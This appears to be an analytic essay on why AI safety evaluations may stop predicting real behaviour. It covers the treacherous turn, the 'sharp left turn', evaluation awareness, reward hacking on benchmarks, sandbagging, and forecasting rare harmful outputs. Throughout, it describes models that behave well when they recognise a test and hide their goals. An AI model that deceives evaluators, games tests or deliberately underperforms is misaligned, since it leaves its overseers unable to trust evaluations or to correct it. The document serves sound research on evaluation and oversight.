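The effect of having more options can be written as a formula. Let U(π) be how highly the AI rates a policy π, and V(π) how good the policy is for people, with zero for not running the AI at all. Let π₁ be the policy with the highest U among the few available during testing, and π₂ the one with the highest U among the many available later. The problem arises when

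V(π₁) > 0 but V(π₂) < 0.

Suppose an AI maximises smiles. During testing it can earn 10 smiles by doing its job well, and later it can get 1,000 by giving people heroin. The best way to achieve its goal has changed, though the goal is the same. In a treacherous turn, by contrast, the AI already expects a bad long-term result while its programmers expect a good one. A simulated supply of heroin might therefore expose the smile-maximiser, but an AI planning a treacherous turn would refuse the heroin if it suspected a test.

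In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's capabilities start to carry over to situations far from its training but its good behaviour does not. He reasons that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, whereas nothing comparable pulls an AI towards the goals its developers want. He compares this to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people invented contraception once they could reason well.

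Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the experiments with misspecified rewards, made a broader and milder case in 2022. He argued that extrapolating trends is risky because increases in scale often bring new kinds of behaviour. He listed four such changes in AI: the rise of machine learning around 1995, deep neural networks around 2015, learning from a few examples in 2020, and grokking in 2021. Judging by these dates, breaks in trends are becoming more frequent. Four examples are weak evidence for that, as Steinhardt partly acknowledged, because recent changes come to mind more easily. He did not claim that every change is abrupt, and used "phase transition" only for the sharp ones.

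### Were the measures validated in narrow conditions?

The clearest support for the premise about validation comes from tests of dangerous behaviour. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of properties such as reward hacking, strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and applied to real use. None scored highly on applying to real use.

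This finding also raises an objection to the premise, which implies that the measures were once good. A test can't lose validity if it never predicted behaviour in real use. The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified were there from the start, and Castle Bravo's designers may simply have miscalculated. People who discover such an error late may mistake it for the effect of a new mechanism.

The premise fits tests of capability better. METR reported increasingly clear cases of reward hacking only in 2025, so before then most passing scores probably came from models that had done the task. In Haavelmo's terms, cheating had a large potential influence on the scores but little factual influence.

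The philosopher John Danaher has put forward a "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. It holds that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should establish whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. But constraints can stop a mechanism from appearing, just as a flat test track hides the effect of hills, so rigour helps only if testers vary the conditions that will change after release.

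### Will more capable models acquire new mechanisms?

Cheating and evaluation awareness have already appeared in models. We don't yet know whether later models will acquire other new mechanisms, especially the ability and inclination to deceive evaluators consistently.

Steinhardt himself gave a strong reason for caution about this premise in a companion essay, where he argued that experimental findings often still hold after qualitative changes. For example, researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny alterations to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Networks have changed greatly since then, but they still have this weakness, and training on altered images is still the main partial remedy. Researchers also found around 2016 that networks first trained on a lot of general data need fewer examples to learn a new task. The number needed kept falling until models could learn some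 tasks from a handful of examples.

His third example is how neural networks behave in unfamiliar situations. He rated them at about 8 on a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 10 for exactly what the developers intended. A network that has seen only American street signs might misread a French one, but it would probably make one of a few plausible errors, such as ignoring the text or mistaking the sign for a similar American one.

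Biology has a longer record of learning from simple systems. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria, though some biologists doubted they could learn much from anything so simple. The work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which made genetic engineering possible. Jacques Monod's research on how a gut bacterium switches its genes on and off also revealed principles that apply to humans.

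These are good reasons not to discard everything learned from current models, but they give less reason to trust test scores. The findings that lasted were general ones about how networks or cells work, whereas a test score depends on many relations and can fail when any one of them changes. For instance, the weakness to altered images persisted through several generations of networks, but that did not make any benchmark valid. Biologists also already knew a lot about humans, which helped them judge which findings would carry over. They knew, for example, that humans don't reproduce by splitting in two as bacteria do.

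Steinhardt also accepted that measurements would be unreliable if an AI were deceptive and much smarter than its evaluators. He hoped to avoid that situation, and thought that "do what people want" and "fool people" were among only a few natural ways for a network to generalize from its training. If so, a little extra information could select the first. But both produce the same answers in a test, so the information has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's internal activity.

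The evidence that models become aware of being evaluated as they become more capable is also mixed. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models from three families. Manek used a probe, a calculation for detecting a pattern in a network's activity that separates test prompts from prompts in ordinary use.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | AUROC of the probe |
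|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.5. With 400 test items, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so the drop in Qwen's score between 3 and 7 billion parameters is probably real. These results count against the claim by Chaudhary and colleagues in 2025 that awareness grows as a power of model size. But the models are small by 2026 standards, and size may be the wrong control variable, since Hobbhahn's evidence links growing awareness to reinforcement learning.

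Uuk and colleagues were even more sceptical about situational awareness, a model's broader knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, judging it "weakly implausible" on the evidence they reviewed. However, that evidence covers models available up to mid-2025, before Apollo and OpenAI reported the rise in awareness from 2% to 20.6%. The verdict also depends heavily on how strictly the researchers score the studies, and more generous scoring could reverse it.

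### Will the onset be fast compared with evaluations?

Soares expects a leap in capability, and again argues by analogy with evolution. For millions of years, no animal flew faster or higher than birds, and then humans built aircraft. Commenters on his post question how much this analogy proves. One points out that evolution selects behaviour directly, whereas some AI systems learn a model of the world and a goal separately, which gives developers more chances to correct the goal.

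*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* summarises a more specific objection from the AI researcher Quintin Pope. He argues that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on far more knowledge to each other. Language models already absorb human knowledge on a huge scale, so he thinks they have no similar leap left to make.

The review replies that transmitting ideas is only part of progress. People also judge which ideas make sense, without needing an experiment each time, and keep building on the good ones. When the review appeared, publicly available AI models had little ability to accumulate ideas lastingly in this way, so an AI that gained it might still improve very quickly. This is a reasonable reply to Pope, but it shows only that a leap is possible, and neither side has measured how long one would take.

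A more practical objection is that weak forms of a mechanism usually appear before strong ones. In just 1 or 2% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it might be in a test, and METR reported reward hacking a year before it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators had time to respond to both behaviors.

Arbital uses a fable to show how programmers can waste an early warning. An AI that wants to produce smiles starts tickling people, and the programmers train it to stop, but it still wants smiles. Later it understands people well enough to predict that the programmers would also object to heroin, so it hides its interest in giving people the drug. The programmers had removed only a weak form of the problem, which left the system looking safe. The fable is deliberately simple, but Hobbhahn has a similar worry about suppressing the signs of evaluation awareness.

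Even a gradual change can seem sudden if evaluators test only a few models. Suppose that capability doubles from one tested model to the next, and that a new mechanism's share of the outcome follows a Hill curve. The share takes 6.3/H doublings to rise from 10% to 90%, where H is the Hill coefficient. With H = 1, evaluators would test about six models during this rise. With H = 8, the rise takes about 0.8 of a doubling and could happen between two tests.

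Developers can shorten the gaps between tests because they choose when to test. If they tested four saved versions for each doubling, they would get about three readings during even the steep change. Outside evaluators who see only finished models cannot do this. The speed premise therefore depends partly on testing schedules, and is more likely to be true for these evaluators than for developers.

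More frequent tests help less against a treacherous turn, because an AI that is waiting for an opportunity changes its behaviour when the opportunity arrives, even if its abilities have grown slowly.

### Would the scores show it?

Yudkowsky defends the last premise with a story about a con man. Suppose someone promises to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, but the deal would also let them steal ten billion from you. You can't test their honesty on Tuesday by asking for five-dollar bills, because a con man would hand them over as readily as an honest person would. The likelihood ratio is about 1:1, so receiving the bills is hardly evidence either way.

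Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model an 80% chance of being safe, a 10% chance of being careless and a 10% chance of being deceptive. A careless model misbehaves in 1% of tests, but safe and deceptive models never misbehave in tests, so the tests cannot distinguish between those two. After 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the chance that the model is careless has fallen to about 0.0005%, while the chance that it is deceptive has risen slightly, to 11%.

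Yudkowsky told the story in reply to Danaher, who had objected that the idea of a treacherous turn seriously limits what we can know, because it seems to mean that no amount of empirical evidence could rule one out. Yudkowsky agrees that short-term outward behaviour can't rule one out, but he thinks monitoring an AI's reasoning could still work, particularly if the record began before the AI could think of hiding anything.

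A ratio of exactly 1:1 also requires the model to recognise every test, or to behave well whenever it is in doubt. Suppose instead that a deceptive model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it fails to recognise, and that the tests are independent.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of no misbehaviour in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

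A clean record is still strong evidence that a model is not deceptive if the model recognises 95% of tests, but it is almost worthless if the model recognises 99.9%. The record therefore loses almost all of its value as evidence within the last 5 percentage points, which is much more sudden than the steady rise in awareness would suggest. Real tests also share clues, so a model that recognises one may recognise many, and 1,000 similar tests provide less evidence than the table implies.

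Current models are probably well short of this, and evaluators have sometimes noticed the problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. The premise was false in that case only because the model wrote its suspicion down.

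Soares adds that models will improve on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, which will create a "false sense of security". This makes his prediction hard to test, because good results would be expected whether or not he is right. He admits that people who doubt him now may keep doubting until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence or systems that pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn could change his mind, but he cannot specify those levels in advance. The four premises are easier to check separately, because evaluators can measure how much cheating or awareness changes between models.

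### What evaluators can check

The most direct safeguard is to measure the new behaviour, as METR does when reviewers look for cheating. But measures of evaluation awareness give conflicting results. When Manek asked models whether a prompt was a test, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters was right only 51% of the time, although it had the highest probe score, 0.87. Only 60% of its answers were usable, so poor formatting may explain part of the gap. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found at least three aspects of awareness that were only weakly related. Only one of the 15 correlations between its measures was statistically significant. An evaluator who tracks a single measure could miss the kind of awareness that matters.

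Another safeguard is to compare measures with different weaknesses. If automatic scoring and human reviewers each miss 30% of cheating attempts independently, together they miss 9%, but the second check adds nothing if both miss the same attempts. Human reviewers are therefore a good complement to a scoring program, while two behavioural tests with similar prompts may fail together.

Evaluators can also watch whether benchmarks stop agreeing, but the correlation between two tests also falls when the models being compared become more alike. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 across all models. Among top models whose scores on one test vary only a quarter as much, it would be about 0.46 even if nothing had gone wrong. A better warning is a model whose score on one test is far from what its other scores predict, though this would still miss an exploit that raises every score.

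Checking scores against real outcomes comes closest to testing validity. Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic tests, reports of incidents after release, and independent evaluators who can update their methods as models change. They also point out that nobody can responsibly let an AI escape to find out whether a test predicts escapes, and that after the most severe failures people might be unable to detect the cause or recover.

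### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in tests, but evaluators may still be able to forecast them. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* estimates the probability p that each prompt produces a harmful response, even if none has occurred yet. The researchers found that −ln p for the riskiest prompt tends to fall as a power of the number of prompts, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time that number grows tenfold.

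For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or to three-quarters of its earlier value. Repeating this step gives the following forecast.

| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Chance of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.6% |
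| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.9 | 5% |

The actual method fits a line to several of the highest scores, which makes it less sensitive to any one prompt. In tests on dangerous information, Anthropic extrapolated from small samples of prompts to much larger ones, for example from 900 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. In tests where a model could choose to seek power or preserve itself, the average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

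These results are useful, but in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a case where the method consistently fails. They used real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

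They identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The pattern among the riskiest prompts must continue beyond the range tested, and the test set must include the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to an especially dangerous kind. A test set of a million would probably contain none, while 10 billion prompts in real use would contain about 100. The tested prompts could fit the line perfectly and still give no information about the dangerous kind. Like the hill in Haavelmo's example, these prompts are missing from the data used to make the prediction.

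Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands for real use, and train the model so that its results on the test set predict its worst results on the large set. This cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must protect a password, and by 14 in a simple maze with traps. In the maze, ordinary training on the task worked about as well. The method also needs examples of the dangerous inputs, so it is unlikely to protect against a kind that nobody has collected.

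*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related approach to estimate the chance that at least one of n future prompts will exceed a given level of risk. The researchers tested it on 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. They randomly assigned 30% of these prompts to evaluation and 70% to simulated use. Most requests probably appear in both sets in different words, so this mainly tests the method on new wordings rather than new kinds of request.

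All these forecasts also extrapolate from a few prompts to many for the same model. A good forecast for one model may not hold for its successor, which could respond differently to the same prompts.

### How long it takes to confirm a change

Evaluators checking whether a benchmark still predicts real performance may get only one observation from each frontier model, the gap between its score and its results in practice. If so, the detection-delay formula from the methods section gives a delay of about 14 models to detect a shift of one standard deviation, with one false alarm per 1,000 models on average. At four frontier models a year, that is three and a half years. A more exact calculation for CUSUM gives about 10 models, or two and a half years, which is still too slow to guide decisions about the next release.

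Accepting more false alarms makes detection somewhat faster. At one false alarm per 20 models, the formula gives a delay of about six models, although it is only a rough guide at such a high rate. A shift of three standard deviations would take only one or two models to detect, even at the stricter rate.

The delay is much shorter for changes that evaluators can observe within a single model. If the share of attempts that involve cheating rises from 1% to 5%, the same formula gives a delay of about 170 attempts. METR makes more than 600 attempts in an evaluation, so it could detect this change in the first model that showed it, provided its reviewers recognised the cheating and the attempts were independent. Data on individual attempts are therefore far more useful for early detection than a chart with one point per model.

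### Which measures are most exposed

A single new mechanism affects averages over many capability tests the least. If a model cheats on five of 50 equally weighted tests and gains 20 points on each, the average rises by 2 points. An average can still fail suddenly if one exploit works on most of the tests.

Scores on tests of a single ability are more likely to change suddenly, because a model may succeed at a task its predecessor always failed. Steinhardt's example is translation by GPT-3 models, whose scores on a standard scale rose from about 5 to 25 as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. Forecasts based on earlier models then fail, but the test can still measure the new model correctly. Giving partial credit may reveal progress earlier, although the dispute over scoring applies here too. Testing each new model before release should catch the change, but neither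 method works if the model deliberately does badly.

Behavioural tests are the most vulnerable to sudden failure, because a model that recognises a test can change its behaviour to affect the result. For these tests, most of the evidence only partly supports the argument's premises. Researchers have never shown that the tests predict behaviour in real use, awareness of being tested has increased in some important models, and nobody has enough measurements to say how suddenly that awareness changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that probes could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it studied, with AUROC scores above 0.7. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that they use it to deceive anyone.

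It also means that evaluators can examine more than the model's answers. To find a trustworthy business partner, Yudkowsky suggests choosing someone who has worn a thought recorder since birth, so that the record includes the moment they first thought of learning to fool it, if they ever did. A developer could do something similar by saving a model's reasoning and internal activity from early in training. The most valuable records would come from before the model could recognise a test, so the developer would have to start saving them before any sign of a problem.
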